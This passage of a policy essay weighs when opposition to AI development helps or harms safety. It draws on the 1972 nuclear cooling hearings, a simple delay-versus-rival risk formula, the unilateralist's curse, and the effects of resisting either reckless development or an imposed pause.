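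There is better evidence that opposition can move a project elsewhere. In August 2025, Tucson's city council refused to bring a large data centre project inside the city. The developer kept the site and went ahead under county rules, but with a new cooling system that needed much less water. Residents lost some control over the project, although the project itself improved. In China, some users of the AI companions restricted in 2026 moved to other platforms or tried to rebuild them at home. Neither case involved a developer taking dangerous research to a country with weaker rules. The large data centres that American companies have planned in the Gulf have more to do with cheap energy and investment than with protests in the United States.

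A steward might also rush to finish before its opponents can stop it, as Critch feared. Some landowners in North Carolina did something similar when the presence of an endangered woodpecker could stop them from felling trees. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found that owners near existing colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, before the birds could move in. An AI company that expected a ban next year would have a similar reason to start a large training run now. There is no good public evidence that any company has done so, and such a rush would be hard to recognise because competition already gives every leading company a reason to hurry.

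Finally, resistance takes money and attention. After the attacks of 2026, Lubrano advised companies to assess threats, protect their staff and build backups so that one attack could not disable a whole system. The money is trivial for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres, but managers' attention is scarcer. Some of this security would also make AI safer. Tighter control over who can copy a dangerous model, unlike guards outside an executive's house, helps stop rivals from stealing it.

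### How resistance could make AI safer

Opponents of nuclear power made American reactors safer in the 1970s. If a reactor loses its normal cooling water, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests around 1970, much of the emergency water never reached the simulated core. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, publicised the problem, and local opponents raised it whenever a company applied for a licence to run a reactor.

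The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, eventually agreed to a national hearing, which began in January 1972 and took up 125 days. Under questioning, some of the commission's own researchers admitted that they shared the critics' doubts. The commission then tightened its rules, for example by lowering the maximum temperature that the metal around the fuel could reach in an accident. In 1974, Congress split the commission so that no single agency would both promote and regulate nuclear power.

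Nobody can say how many accidents these changes prevented, and the critics thought the new rules were still too weak. Stricter rules also helped make reactors more expensive, which may have kept some coal plants running. Still, the opponents had found a real fault that the regulator had played down, because they understood the engineering and officials had to answer them in public. Abiri recommends similar arrangements for AI, in which ordinary people can bring challenges, an impartial reviewer considers them, and remedies correct the rule as well as the individual decision.

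Protest also helped repair the damage in Pakistan. The deans of twelve American schools of public health wrote to President Obama in January 2013 to object to the CIA's use of vaccination as cover for spying. The White House later announced that the CIA had promised not to do it again.

Opposition to AI has already won several changes:

- In May 2025, OpenAI abandoned a plan to end its non-profit parent's control of the company, after objections from former employees, charities and two state attorneys general. Under agreements reached in October, a safety committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model.
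- California's law of September 2025 makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and protects employees who report serious dangers. It followed a long campaign in which the governor had vetoed a stricter bill.
- In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, after parents had sued it over their children's deaths.

These are changes in rules and promises, and it is too early to say how many people they have protected. Companies might have made some of these changes anyway. The last is most directly connected to harm that had already happened, while the first two are meant to reduce risks that nobody can yet measure.

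Resistance can also help by slowing a project down. If it leaves a company short of electricity or engineers, the company has to wait, and in the meantime researchers may learn how to control its next system. The delay helps only if someone uses it for such work, and it helps more if it affects every developer, because otherwise it may only change which one leads.

### When the same act helps or harms

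Whether a delay reduces the risk depends on the leading project and on whoever might overtake it. Resistance makes a catastrophe less likely when

(1 − q)D + qV < R

Here R is the risk if the leader carries on as planned, D is the risk if it finishes first after a delay, and V is the risk if a rival finishes first. The chance that the delay lets the rival finish first is q.

Suppose the leader's project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and resistance delays it, allowing extra safety work that reduces the chance to 6 per cent. A less careful rival's project has a 20 per cent chance. Resistance then lowers the overall risk as long as the rival has less than a 29 per cent chance of overtaking the leader. The table changes one of these illustrative figures at a time.

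| Change to the example | Resistance helps if the rival's chance of overtaking is below (per cent) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 29 |
| The leader wastes the delay, so its risk falls only to 9 per cent | 9 |
| The leader is more reckless, with a 15 per cent risk to begin with | 64 |
| The rival is more careful, with a 12 per cent risk | 67 |

Secrecy, haste and lost cooperation would all make the delay less useful, as in the second row. A public hearing and a firebombing might therefore delay a project by the same number of months but have opposite effects on safety, because the hearing forces the company to explain its tests and the firebombing gives it a reason to hide them.

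Nobody knows the true risks, so people act on their own estimates, and neither experts inside a project nor people outside it are sure to judge well. A steward has seen its internal tests but may profit greatly from going ahead. Its opponents know less about the system but have less to gain from playing down the danger. Critics of reactors' emergency cooling systems judged the risk better than the regulator did. German voters seem to have judged it worse than reactor operators did, perhaps because people notice a nuclear accident much more than deaths from coal smoke.

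The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will act on a mistake. Suppose ten groups could each sabotage a project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a safe project for a dangerous one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them attacks it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

Bostrom and fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It also affects builders. If ten companies could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a safe one, there is the same 65 per cent chance that at least one builds it. Opponents who share and debate their evidence before acting are less likely to make this mistake, which is one advantage of courts and public hearings over secret attacks.

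### Resistance to imposed development

If one company is racing ahead carelessly, and its competitors are no more reckless, opposition is likely to make the transition safer. Lawsuits, strikes and strict permits would give people more time to find problems. This is the strongest objection to the claim that an illegitimate transition is dangerous, because the people who reject the steward would be protecting everyone else from it.

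The claim that resistance increases the danger is more convincing when the steward is careful and intends to use its lead for safety work. Suppose it is twelve months ahead and plans to use six of those months for testing. If sabotage or resignations delay it by eight months, it has only four left, and it must either cut the tests short or risk being overtaken. A law that slowed every developer by eight months would leave its lead intact. Opponents who can restrain only the most cautious company, perhaps because it is the only one that listens to them, could therefore increase the danger. Something similar happened in February 2026, when Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use and the defence department turned to OpenAI.

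### Resistance to an imposed pause

Under a pause, the most important form of resistance is to keep building AI. If the pause is justified, this is directly dangerous, unlike a protest against a data centre. The people who carry on will tend to be those who worry least about the risk. They will also have to work in secret, without outside testers or a regulator they can report accidents to. Covert state projects would be the worst case, because governments have more money and can hide more of their work.

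The French experience is only partly reassuring. In December 2019, 58 per cent of car drivers were still exceeding 80 km/h, but the new limit had saved lives because each driver who slowed down reduced the danger a little. But a pause on superintelligence might fail completely if a single developer ignored it. Partial compliance would still help if it left the remaining projects with fewer chips and researchers, giving inspectors more time to find them.

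But the people who impose a pause could also be wrong about the risk, as Germany probably was about its reactors. A pause that lasted too long might cause deaths by delaying new medicines, and a badly written one might forbid research on how to control AI. Companies and scientists who challenged it in court, or asked for exemptions, would then be doing what the nuclear critics did in 1972. Building AI in secret is a much worse way to correct such a mistake. If opponents wrongly stop a safe project, someone can usually restart it later, but builders who ignore a justified pause may cause harm that no one can undo.
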